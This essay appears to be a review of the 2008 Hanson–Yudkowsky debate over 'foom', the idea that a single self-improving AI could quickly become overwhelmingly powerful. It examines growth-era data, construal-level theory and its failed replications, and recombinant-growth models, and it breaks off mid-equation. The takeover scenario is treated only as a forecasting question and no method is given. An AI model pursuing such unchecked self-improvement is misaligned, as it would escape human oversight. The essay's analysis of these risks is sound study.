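# Hanson's charge that "foom" arguments are too abstract, and Yudkowsky's reply (2008)

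## The 2008 debate and the dispute over abstractions

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they wrote together, about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it went from weak to overwhelmingly powerful before anyone could catch up. They called such a rise "foom", or a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky thought it was a serious possibility, but Hanson thought it was very unlikely, and one of his main complaints was that the case for it was too abstract.

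That complaint had two parts. The first was a psychological claim that people picture distant things, including the far future, in a skewed and schematic way. The second was a methodological rule that people should show a concept is useful on familiar cases before trusting it on an unfamiliar one. Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent much of November arguing over which concepts to use before Hanson set out either part in full.

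Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the university's page *Robin D. Hanson*. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley when it collected the debate's posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The exchange also covered brain emulation and the design of "friendly" AI, according to a LessWrong overview. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) dates the exchange from a first skirmish in June 2008 and reports on a live rematch. The audience there favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

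Hanson opened the main run of posts on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool. It plans to spend millions on a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Over the next three days he compared UberTool with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart had seen early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled group devoted to building them. The group displaced almost nothing, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explained that good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He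 asked why anyone who found UberTool far-fetched should find a self-improving AI more plausible.

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson summarised where he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed and differed. He thought they both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact and to arrive, more likely than not, within a century. Programmers might write it by hand, or they might copy a particular human brain into software, creating what the two agreed a few days later to call an "em". Hanson thought ems would probably come first, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding, but he considered this a modest difference. They disagreed more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

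Yudkowsky did not address the number in his reply. He pointed out that I. J. Good had described the idea long before him, as an "intelligence explosion" in which a smart mind makes itself smarter. Hanson answered that earlier descriptions were hand-wavy compared with the detail economists expect of an argument about growth. In a later interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he still put the chance that a fast takeoff ends the world at less than 1%.

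Hanson thought his and Yudkowsky's odds differed because they used different abstractions. An abstraction here is a concept that groups different things so that what people learn about some of them can apply to the others. Hanson took his from economists who study growth. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had tested on a range of events.

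### Growth and optimization

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article he wrote for IEEE Spectrum that June, Hanson had described the past as a series of long, steady eras of growth with rare, abrupt jumps between them. He measured growth by population for hunters and farmers, and by world output for the last few centuries. Within each era, the measure doubled at a roughly fixed interval.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
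|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 so far | about 60-fold |
| Next (forecast) | a week to a month | | 60- to 250-fold |

Hanson more tentatively placed an era of growing animal brains before the hunting era. If the eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next jump is already due. If the present era lasts for sixteen doublings, as he reckoned the era of brains did, the jump should come by about 2075. His estimate of "a week to a month" for the next doubling time is faster than his own multipliers give, since the present fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. He did not claim much precision, and told Yudkowsky he saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

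Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles every month differs from foom because he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He argued that the next jump in growth would have to relieve the one lasting shortage, human labour, which earns about two thirds of income in rich countries, and that cheap ems would do this for everyone who could buy or rent them. The growth record alone cannot show that the gains would spread so widely, so he also argued that innovations leak to competitors. The first living things left no rivals, but the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He found it hard to see the leading team in a race to build ems getting much more than a year ahead.

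Yudkowsky's central concept was *optimization*, by which he meant the power to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If a car's atoms were rearranged at random, the result would almost certainly not travel at all, let alone as well as the car did. An optimizer is anything that reliably produces such rare good designs, as natural selection and the human mind do.

Yudkowsky argued in a post of 23 June that, for nearly all of history, the products of a design process had not changed the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve how natural selection works. Human brains produced science, but the brain itself stayed as it was when farming began. He allowed a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how selection works, and thought each had started a new epoch. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would be different, he argued, because any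 progress it made in designing minds would directly improve the mind doing the designing. He called this kind of feedback "recursion".

He explained its effect with the example of a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed *c*, the distance covered is *x = ct*, a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that *dx/dt = kx*, the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky described this as folding a graph in on itself. Unchanged human brains were already producing accelerating technological progress, so he expected the folded version to grow faster than exponentially.

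Yudkowsky also gave an example of feedback that levels off. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. If it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more speed-ups, the next round brings the total to 24%, the one after to 24.8%, and the total levels off at 25%, because each gain is only a fifth the size of the one before. If each gain had been larger than the last, the gains would have kept growing. He therefore predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or go foom, with only a narrow range in between. He conceded that the folded graph was an analogy that could support qualitative predictions at best.

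### The outside view and the weak inside view

The two approaches call for different kinds of evidence. Yudkowsky (2008) addressed this difference in *The Weak Inside View*, on the same day that Hanson reviewed the debate. He recalled a conversation in Oxford in which Hanson had proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves, which Yudkowsky had never thought to do. He defended his reluctance by sorting problems according to the forecasts they allow.

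Engineers can plot a moon rocket's path before launch because they can predict each part of the problem precisely. People planning a project tend to be too optimistic and run into problems they did not foresee, so they do better to forecast from how similar projects turned out, a method called the outside view. Yudkowsky thought the outside view also fails for something new, where the underlying causes have changed, because people end up arguing over which past cases count as similar. For such cases he recommended what he called the weak inside view, in which the forecaster reasons about causes but draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors one side.

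Anyone can claim that their case is too new to be judged by past ones, a problem Yudkowsky recognized in an earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. One speaker says that after watching many humans sleep, you can expect the next human to sleep about eight hours, but you should be less sure about a cat. The other asks what will stop a software manager from claiming that his project is as unlike all others as a cat is unlike a human. The first replies that such managers are fools. Even if they are, that does not settle how different a new case must be before past cases stop being a reliable guide, and Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about that.

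Yudkowsky tested an abstraction by looking at the causes behind it. He would not have bet against someone who in 2008 extended Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster than people, because human engineers thinking at human speed were part of what had produced the trend. He argued that replacing them with much faster minds ought to speed up progress, even if nobody can say by how much.

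A reader objected in the comments that computers do more of the work of chip design with each generation, yet the doubling time has not shrunk, because the design problems also get harder. The reader added that people who predicted departures from this trend had been wrong. Yudkowsky replied that ten years at a million times human speed is ten million years of thought, and that the reader expected this to yield chips only a hundred times faster. He then admitted that he did not know how to take the disagreement further. The objection shows that faster tools can feed back into research without visibly accelerating it. It is weaker against a case in which humans no longer take part, because every generation so far had still involved humans working at the same speed as before.

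Another reader complained that a forecast without dates can never be proved wrong. Yudkowsky said that he could not supply numbers he did not have. Hanson's model is easier to prove wrong because it gives time frames. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected that within a century or so the economy would shift to doubling every month or faster, and that the shift would take less than five years.

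### The hammer and the hemlock

Hanson disliked having his method labelled "surface analogy" while Yudkowsky's counted as deep. On 19 November he replied with "Abstraction, Not Analogy", which argues, mostly through the example of a hammer, that whether a likeness is superficial depends on what you want to know. To work out how hard the hammer hits, you need only its length, the mass of its head and its recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. To judge it as wall art, you need its texture and colour. A mask with the same texture and colours would be a good guide to how the hammer would look on the wall, but not to the effort of carrying it around.

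Hanson defended abstraction, writing that its whole point is to let people compare different things and apply what they have learned from one to another. The development of machine minds will differ in its details from everything before it, but earlier events may still be informative. In his view, both he and Yudkowsky were using abstractions, and the issue was whose abstractions suited the purpose.

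Yudkowsky commented that nobody could have predicted the origin of life from its overall similarity to any earlier event, although the atoms involved behaved as atoms always had. Causal reasoning can apply to new things if they are new arrangements of familiar parts. Hanson, exasperated, asked whether he had completely failed to communicate.

The next day Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered that categories are never neutral, because to draw one is to tell people to "lump these things together for predictive purposes". He argued that anyone who uses the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already assumed most of what they set out to prove. (The 2013 book replaces "singularity" with "transition" in some of these lines, which obscures how much of the complaint was about the word.) He wanted to know where a category came from, and he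 contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to observe that Socrates resembles other people, and that people who drink hemlock die. The other is to reason from his biochemistry that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. Someone who knew how organic molecules behave could predict this without having seen a poisoning.

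One reader thought the comparison unfair, since a five-year-old might make the first prediction and a college graduate the second. The example also helps Hanson's case more than Yudkowsky seems to have noticed. The biochemist's forecast is trustworthy because chemists have tested their concepts on many other molecules. "Optimization" had no comparable record of testing, and another reader said it was just as broad as Hanson's "singularity".

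Yudkowsky made a good point about Hanson's hammer example. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. Shape matters too, which people recognize when they picture packing and carrying a thin ten-foot pin in a toolkit. The choice of abstraction therefore already depended on a causal picture. Hanson's examples also all examined the hammer itself, whereas he drew his conclusion about AI by putting it in a class with very different things, such as farming.

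Hanson replied in the comments that he was relying on more than a list of past events. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden speed-up in growth in a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and that economists had concepts for such systems, which thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out. This is a better argument than the list of past jumps, but Yudkowsky doubted how well those concepts fit a mind that redesigns itself.

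Hanson had tried in June to test Yudkowsky's theory that changes to the optimizer matter most. If it were true, the great accelerations of the past should coincide with such changes, and he did not think farming and industry fit that pattern. On 21 November, Yudkowsky objected in "Observing Optimization" that growth rates were the wrong measure, because a better wolf may replace the old kind without increasing the number of wolves. Hanson replied that if the abstractions did not connect to the historical record, he hoped they connected to some other data. Yudkowsky said that depended on how much weight he meant to put on the abstractions.

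Hanson has kept to this position. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post, he grants that abstract reasoning is fast and helps people carry understanding from well-known cases to obscure ones. What he warns against is trusting abstractions that nobody has checked, and he calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. In 2008 the argument went on in these posts:

- **26 November:** Hanson's "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", on construal-level theory, the psychological theory that people think more abstractly about whatever is remote from them.
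- **3 December:** Hanson's "Test Near, Apply Far", which states his rule of method.
- **4 December:** Yudkowsky's "Underconstrained Abstractions", his reply to that rule.
- **7 December:** Hanson's "Wrapping Up".
- **8 December:** Yudkowsky's "True Sources of Disagreement".

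## Does distance bias our picture of the future?

Hanson took the psychology in his post of 26 November from a new article in *Science*, "The Psychology of Transcending the Here and Now" by Nira Liberman and Yacov Trope. The two psychologists had been working on construal-level theory for about ten years. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are further away. The distance can be in time or space, but it can also be social (a stranger is further away than a friend) or a matter of likelihood (a long shot is further away than a sure thing).

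Minds plausibly work this way because a vaguer description is more likely to fit a distant situation you know little about. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) give the example of asking someone to play a CD, which only works where people own CDs, while asking them to "play some music" works almost anywhere.

Hanson quoted a long extract on the experiments behind the theory. In one kind, participants had to recognize objects in fragmented pictures, which requires seeing the whole rather than the pieces. Soderberg and colleagues describe a version in which researchers told some participants that they had a 95% chance of taking the full test later, and told others that they had a 5% chance. Everyone then tried some practice pictures, and the people who thought the full test unlikely did better. This is surprising, since you might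 expect the others to have tried harder.

Other experiments were closer to forecasting. People who imagined a more distant event sorted the objects that went with it into fewer, broader groups. When a series had recently departed from its general trend, people predicting what would come next relied more on the trend if the series came from somewhere far away. Students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected the experiment to take place later. That last result looks most like an error, because delaying an experiment doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

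### How the theory has held up

In 2008 Hanson had good reason to think this was solid science. Soderberg and colleagues later pooled 125 studies of whether distance makes people think more abstractly. On average, people in the "distant" groups scored 0.475 standard deviations above people in the "near" groups. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. When Soderberg and colleagues allowed for 39 studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.299.

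Even that estimate is probably too high. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison of pooled estimates with large multi-laboratory replications on 15 psychology topics. The pooled estimates were nearly three times as large on average, and standard corrections for publication bias, including the one Soderberg and colleagues used, hardly narrowed the gap. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues report in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026) that Maier and colleagues got an effect near zero when they reanalysed the construal-level studies with a newer method.

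Statisticians disagree about that method too. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method can shrink estimates of real effects, so an estimate near zero does not show that there is no effect. But an earlier post on the same blog, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), found no credible evidence for the theory despite a large literature of significant results. Reanalysis could not settle the matter, and psychologists needed new data.

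Calderon and colleagues collected data from 11,775 people at 78 laboratories. They used a questionnaire that lists everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house", and choosing the second counts as more abstract. In the test of distance in time, participants imagined doing these things either tomorrow or next year. The original 1998 version of this test had 32 participants.

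| Kind of distance | Original effect | Effect in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | no matching study | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social | no matching study | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.92 means that a random person thinking about next year gives more abstract answers than a random person thinking about tomorrow about 74% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, this happens about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The social result was the opposite of the prediction because abstract descriptions also tend to be more flattering, and people chose flattering descriptions for people like themselves. The effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues controlled for how flattering the descriptions were.

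Defenders of the theory blame the replication. According to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, many participants were inattentive, some translations lost the sense of the original, and some instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing. The commentary also reports a new study in which distance in time did have an effect. Some of these complaints look weaker than others. About 17% of participants failed a comprehension check on the instructions, but excluding them changed the estimates very little. Participants also rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow, and scores on the questionnaire shift strongly when researchers ask people to think abstractly.

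A small effect of time has better support. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, published their analysis plan in advance and tested 485 students. Each student picked out the date one day or one year ahead and spent a minute imagining life on that day before answering the questionnaire. The effect was 0.276. Distance may matter a little if people picture the distant time, and hardly at all if they just read the words "next year". However, Sánchez and colleagues list an unpublished study of 897 people that found an effect of 0.18 in the opposite direction.

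None of these studies repeated the experiments that Hanson found most telling. Calderon and colleagues left out the fragmented pictures on Liberman's advice, and they did not test confidence or reliance on trends. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 SIPS conference talk, reported a wider check. Of 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory, repeated with samples two and a half times as large as the originals, 19 failed to replicate.

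Most of the experiments on time that Soderberg and colleagues reviewed compared dates a year apart or less, and only a handful spanned close to ten years, while Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about what might happen over a century. The effects tended to be larger when the dates were further apart, but nobody has shown that this continues over decades. The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that distance in time may make people's thinking slightly more abstract, and that the large effects Hanson relied on were mostly exaggerated.

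### Hanson's argument

In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", Hanson started from the claim that the features of distant thinking bring one another to mind. People thinking about a far-off time also tend to think of strangers, unlikely global events, broad outlines, grand goals and risky action, and they predict with confidence. People thinking about the here and now tend to notice details and quirks, feel unsure, and prefer safe and practical steps. He later called these styles far mode and near mode.

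Hanson then argued that these features "mostly just cannot go together in reality". An event does not become simpler or more global because it is a hundred years away. People in 2108 will have local worries and routine days, and their world will feel near to them. If our picture of 2108 has every feature of distant thinking, some of those features probably come from how we imagine distant events rather than from what 2108 will be like.

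Hanson concluded that people make predictable mistakes about the far future. They are too confident, pay too much attention to unlikely global events, rely too much on trends, theories and loose abstractions, and neglect whether a plan is feasible. His only hint at a target was the question "Sound familiar?", and he mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor foom.

Hanson then argued more bluntly that people readily see history as a march toward a global conflict with a united, alien "them", and make overconfident plans to fight it. They overlook the chance of a future with trillions of quirky creatures who are not so different from us, enjoy simple pleasures and mostly get along. The first picture resembles Yudkowsky's view. He feared that a single alien mind would take over the world, reached that conclusion largely through theory, and wanted to build a friendly one first. Hanson conceded that a bias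 toward seeing things a certain way "doesn't mean they aren't that way", but he thought it should give people pause.

The second step is the weakest. It is a good rule for most distant things, but a foom story gives a reason for several of the features to occur together. If one AI did become overwhelmingly powerful, its effects would be global, and it would be a united and alien "them". Whether any AI will become that powerful is a separate question, and the psychology of distance has no bearing on it.

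### Reversing the bias

Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether Hanson was "trying to reverse stupidity". Even if people are biased toward a future with nine features, the real future may still have some of them. He suggested a more careful version, that people neglect futures with at least one of the opposite features, such as quirky beings, beings much like us, or beings who mostly get along. He admitted that this was less poetic, but said it "paints a substantially different picture of the future".

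Suppose a future could have any of nine features, each independent of the others and with an even chance of turning up. The chance that all nine turn up is one half multiplied by itself nine times, or 1 in 512, and the chance that none does is the same. In the other 510 cases the future is a mixture, and almost half the time it has four or five of the features. Someone who stops expecting the alien conflict and instead expects the peaceful world of quirky creatures has therefore swapped one very unlikely future for another.

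Hanson replied that the bias "does not seem to saturate after one invocation". He thought people have an inborn tendency to keep adding compatible elements to a scenario, however many it already has. He acknowledged that Liberman and Trope had mentioned no data that tested this directly. His claim that people go from one abstract feature to a whole scenario was therefore his own guess.

If the guess is correct, Hanson could be right that people neglect his peaceful future more than any other. Suppose the bias makes people give each of the nine features a two-thirds chance when the real chance is a half. They will then think the future with all nine is about 13 times as likely as it really is. They will give Hanson's future, which has none of them, a chance of 1 in 19,683. That is about 38 times too low, and they will underestimate no other future by as much. Yudkowsky is still right that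 the real chance of Hanson's future is only 1 in 512.

The figure of 1 in 512 assumes that the nine features are independent, but in the foom story they have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that brings all nine, and that otherwise they occur independently as before. The chance of getting all nine is then slightly over 10%, about fifty times the original figure. The whole disagreement is about whether the 10% is reasonable, and neither man's comment addresses that.

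### What a charge of bias can prove

Hanson's warning that people should pause is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself show that foom is unlikely. A bias can weaken the evidence for a story without being evidence against it.

Suppose you give foom a 10% chance before you hear anyone describe it, and people would tell the story with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Hearing it should then raise your estimate to 47%. Now suppose people find such stories so appealing that they would tell this one with probability 0.6 even if it were false. The story should then raise your estimate only to about 13% (0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6)). Your estimate would fall below 10% only if people were more likely to tell the story when it was false than when it was true, and construal-level theory gives no reason to expect that.

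Learning about the bias can still lower someone's confidence. A person who had gone up to 47% because the story sounded right should come back down to 13%. How far anyone should come down in practice is unclear, because the 0.6 is made up and the experiments do not help to set it. They found a tiny difference in how people describe locking a door, and nobody can work out from that how much to lower a forecast about AI.

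The discount also applies only to how plausible a story sounds. Yudkowsky had given reasons for his view, such as his argument about recursion, and a reader who can follow them should judge them directly, whatever made Yudkowsky receptive to them. The charge matters more to a reader who can't follow them and has to rely on how convincing the story feels or how sure its author seems.

### Hanson's own forecasts

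Hanson's forecast of another jump in growth, driven by ems, was also about the distant future. Some of it fits his own list of far-mode features quite well.

| Feature of distant thinking | Foom | Hanson's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a trend | No, it breaks with past growth | Yes, it continues a series of jumps |
| Relies on theory and broad categories | Yes | Yes |
| Happens on a global scale | Yes | Yes |
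| Has a united, alien "them" | Yes | No, ems are copies of many different people |
| Calls for a bold plan to protect grand values | Yes | No |

Foom fits the list better overall, mostly because it is more dramatic. But on trends, the experiments count against Hanson. If distance makes people trust the general trend and ignore recent departures from it, then a forecast that extends a trend across a hundred thousand years of history is likely to seem more convincing than it should. His estimate that foom had less than a 1% chance was also a confident prediction about a distant event. To his credit, he was much less sure that his series of growth jumps would continue, and he later applied the same suspicion to himself in a post called "Doubting My Far Mind". If the charge applies to both men, it gives little reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

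Another complaint about near-far explanations is that they can fit almost anything. Hanson thought that the clustering of features "must bias our thinking both about now and about distant futures", so either side can be accused of bias. A critic can say that people who believe in foom are in far mode and have been carried away by a grand abstraction, or that people who dismiss it are in near mode and are too absorbed in practical detail to take an unprecedented event seriously.

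Yudkowsky's post of 26 November is a good test case. In it he explained why Engelbart's tools had not made Engelbart's group all-powerful. Cutting and pasting, he wrote, speeds up typing but leaves the hard part of writing to the brain, so an expected gain of 20% might really be 2%. He also mentioned that 43 people at Microsoft had a say in the Windows Vista shutdown menu. These details are concrete and concern what is feasible, which should make the post near mode. But he used them to support a general theory about when improvements lead to further improvements, which should make it far mode. Construal-level theory has no rule for deciding between the two, so a critic can pick whichever label suits their conclusion.

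## Must a theory be tested nearby first?

Hanson's rule of method does not depend on the psychology of distance. Even if people pictured the far future without any bias, they would still have to choose which concepts to forecast with. On 3 December 2008 Hanson wrote a short post about that choice, "Test Near, Apply Far". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is very easy to invent abstractions, so most of the ones people could invent are no use.
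2. You find the useful ones by vetting them, which means comparing them with data and with rival abstractions.
3. Vetting is easiest close to home, where people already know a lot.
4. So when you forecast something distant, you should use abstractions that have already worked on close things.

"Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote.

Hanson gave three examples from outside AI. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, could handle topics in the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them against other methods on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time. He also said that someone with a theory of how Newton or Einstein reached their great insights should look for the same process in more ordinary insights, because there are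 so few geniuses to study. And someone who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids in the distant universe should ask where people might find or make it nearby.

Vetting matters a lot if abstractions are easy to invent. Suppose, for example, that one in a thousand is useful, and that 90% of useful ones and 5% of useless ones pass a test on familiar cases. An abstraction that passes one such test still has less than a 2% chance of being useful, because there are so many useless ones. If it passes three independent tests, the chance is about 85%.

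The argument also depends on Hanson's unstated premise that what works on close things will work on distant ones. This is reasonable for the new kind of matter, since physicists have good evidence that the same laws hold everywhere. It is less safe for prediction markets. Traders who bet on next month's sales soon find out whether they were right and get paid, but a trader who bets on the year 2100 will probably be dead by then. A market could therefore do well on every short-term test and still do badly on the distant topics companies had asked about.

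Hanson could use the weaker premise that an abstraction with a good record is a better bet than one with no record. This is enough to support his statement that people who know little about a distant matter have "little choice" but to rely on what has worked nearby. The premise is hard to deny as a general policy, but it can fail in a particular case if you have a specific reason to think that whatever made the abstraction work has changed. Yudkowsky intended his weak inside view for such cases.

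### Human intelligence and the 2008 crash

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with two test cases. He asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. He also asked whether anyone following Hanson's advice could have foreseen that year's financial crash well enough to make money from it, as some people had.

Hanson answered only the question about human intelligence. He said it was very hard to know what evidence such imaginary observers would have had, and conceded that some might not have had enough "to do a decent job".

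This is a real concession, because people who follow the rule may have no good concepts for the events that matter most. An observer who had only ever seen animals could have known a lot about brains and natural selection without expecting cities. But the observer wouldn't necessarily have done better by breaking the rule. They would have had to invent a theory of language and culture and then pick it out from all the other untested theories they could have invented, which looks easy only because we know which one turned out to be right.

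In the case of the crash, the result of testing a theory nearby depends on what counts as "near". Yudkowsky wrote the next day about financial models that leave no way to ask what happens if real estate prices fall. A bank testing such a model would have found that it worked well on the previous ten years of American house prices but not on property busts in other countries. Hanson's rule is a reason to test, but it doesn't specify how wide a range of cases to test on.

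### More than one theory can fit

Yudkowsky replied in full on 4 December in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He understood the appeal of the rule, but he wasn't sure that people could rely on it.

Yudkowsky said that he used checkable concepts where he could. Anyone could compare animals with big and small brains to check his claim that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size. Anyone could also look at the AI of 2008 to check his claim that AI programs rarely share what they have learned. But that didn't mean anyone had checked, and Hanson asked whether any existing research supported the claim about brains. Yudkowsky didn't know of any, but he pointed out that a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and that selection on brain genes had not been anything like a thousand times stronger either. Hanson thought this was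 far from enough, and a comparison of two species is weak evidence for a general law.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that passing a test may not mean much, because several abstractions can fit the same history and still predict different things. He called such abstractions underconstrained. He could have rested his whole case on the sharp rise in ability that came with human intelligence. That argument would have been simple and sounded like established history, but it would have had the same problem. In the calculation above, testing helps only because useful and useless abstractions pass at different rates. If two rival abstractions are both certain to pass, no number of tests will help you choose between them.

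### Combining ideas three at a time

Yudkowsky took his first example from economics, Hanson's own field. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from late November, he had said that economists mostly treat new ideas as coming from outside their models, and had invited readers to correct him. Readers pointed him to endogenous growth theory, in which productivity gains arise inside the economy, and Hanson recommended a paper by Martin Weitzman. Yudkowsky retracted the remark and went to read what they had suggested.

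He replied by describing a model in which people create new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. *N* ideas give *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations and two hundred give 1,313,400, so doubling the ideas multiplies the combinations by about eight. There are soon far more combinations than anyone can explore, so progress depends on how many people are exploring them.

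Yudkowsky objected that people use only one part of this theory, its consequence that there are "more ideas than people to exploit them". Any other theory with that consequence would fit the data just as well, so the data are no evidence for the part about combinations. He added that anyone who tried to build an AI on this account of where ideas come from would quickly find it useless.

Yudkowsky didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly Weitzman (1998), *Recombinant Growth*, which Hanson had recommended. Its main theme is that growth is limited by people's ability to process new ideas rather than to generate them, which matches Yudkowsky's summary. His phrase "three at a time" is slightly inaccurate. Tsur and Zemel (2006), who extend Weitzman's model in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, describe Weitzman's formula as covering any number of ideas at a time, with pairs as their example.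 *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on innovation, also describes Weitzman as combining two ideas. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the number of pairs also grows faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs, and two hundred give 19,900.

The mathematics in Tsur and Zemel's paper supports his main point. Suppose people come up with *H* new combinations in a year and spend *R* on research. The chance π that a given combination turns into a useful idea depends on the spending per combination, *R*/*H*, so the year yields *H* × π(*R*/*H*) useful ideas. When *H* is enormous, *R*/*H* is tiny, and the chance is roughly proportional to it, or *kR*/*H* for some constant *k*. Multiplying by *H* leaves *kR*, so the number of useful ideas depends only on research spending, not on the number of combinations. The growth economist Charles Jones agrees, writing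 in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that the combinatorics "plays essentially no formal role" in Weitzman's growth rate.

But the unused part could start to matter if research became very cheap. Tsur and Zemel note that if the number of combinations were the only limit, growth would be faster than exponential. One world might have ten times as many good ideas as its researchers can use, and another a billion times as many. Their histories so far could look the same, so we can't tell from past growth which one we live in. If AI then multiplied research capacity by a thousand, the first world would soon run short of ideas while the second kept growing.

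Yudkowsky also doubted that the supply of really good ideas was unlimited, and said his friends in venture capital would laugh at that. He suggested modelling ideas as varying in quality instead. Economists had already thought of this. Jones recalls that George Akerlof, at an early seminar on these calculations, asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones also recalls that Samuel Kortum had published a model in 1997 in which each idea's quality is random and people use the best one they have found.

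Jones combined Kortum's approach with Weitzman's and found a way to distinguish his model from Kortum's. Both models can produce steady exponential growth, so economists could not tell them apart by growth rates alone. In Kortum's model, really large improvements are common enough that a constant flow of valuable new ideas is enough to sustain this growth. In Jones's, each improvement is small, so the flow has to rise exponentially. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours Jones's model, although people may file patents and publish papers for other reasons too. Economists needed more data from familiar cases to separate the models, and Hanson wanted people to look at such data.

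Testing a theory nearby first doesn't always settle whether it is right. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a puzzle Jones raised in 1995: over the last century the number of researchers rose much faster than the population, yet economic growth did not speed up. Economists have mainly explained this in two ways. One is that each advance makes the next one harder. The other is that researchers have spread out over more and more products, so the effort behind each product has hardly changed. Both explanations fit the puzzle, but they lead to different forecasts. If the number of researchers stopped growing, economic growth would fade away under the first explanation but could continue under the second.

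### Applying a good theory forward

Even when an abstraction fits the past well, people may disagree about how to apply it to the future. Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the human brain's computing power and extended the trend in computing to predict when a supercomputer would match it. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected AI by about 2008 and underestimated how large the supercomputers of 2008 would be.

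Computers improved even faster than Moravec expected, so his trend was not at fault. But he had said much less about whether an AI would need as much computing power as a brain, or whether AI would arrive as soon as a computer that powerful did. Someone could have thoroughly checked his trend against past data without testing either assumption.

### Moore's Law on its own chips

Yudkowsky's most detailed example was Moore's Law, which people can describe in several ways. Computing power might double with every eighteen months of calendar time, or with every eighteen months of thinking by researchers, or it might grow exponentially because investment grows even faster. Human brains ran at the same speed throughout, so calendar time and thinking time always matched, and the history of computing fits the first two descriptions equally well.

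The two versions make different predictions if researchers start to think faster. Yudkowsky thought it was silly to suppose that chips would have improved on exactly the same dates if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips for the previous fifty years. The next day, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) worked out what would happen instead.

Let *s* be the speed of computers and *t* the time on the calendar. With suitable units, Moore's Law is *s = e^t*. Now let *y* be the time that researchers have experienced. For human researchers *y* and *t* are the same, so *s = e^y* fits the record equally well. Then suppose the researchers are ems and run on the chips they design. At speed *s* they experience *s* years of thinking for every calendar year, which gives:

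*dy/dt = s = e^y*, so *y = −ln(C − t)*

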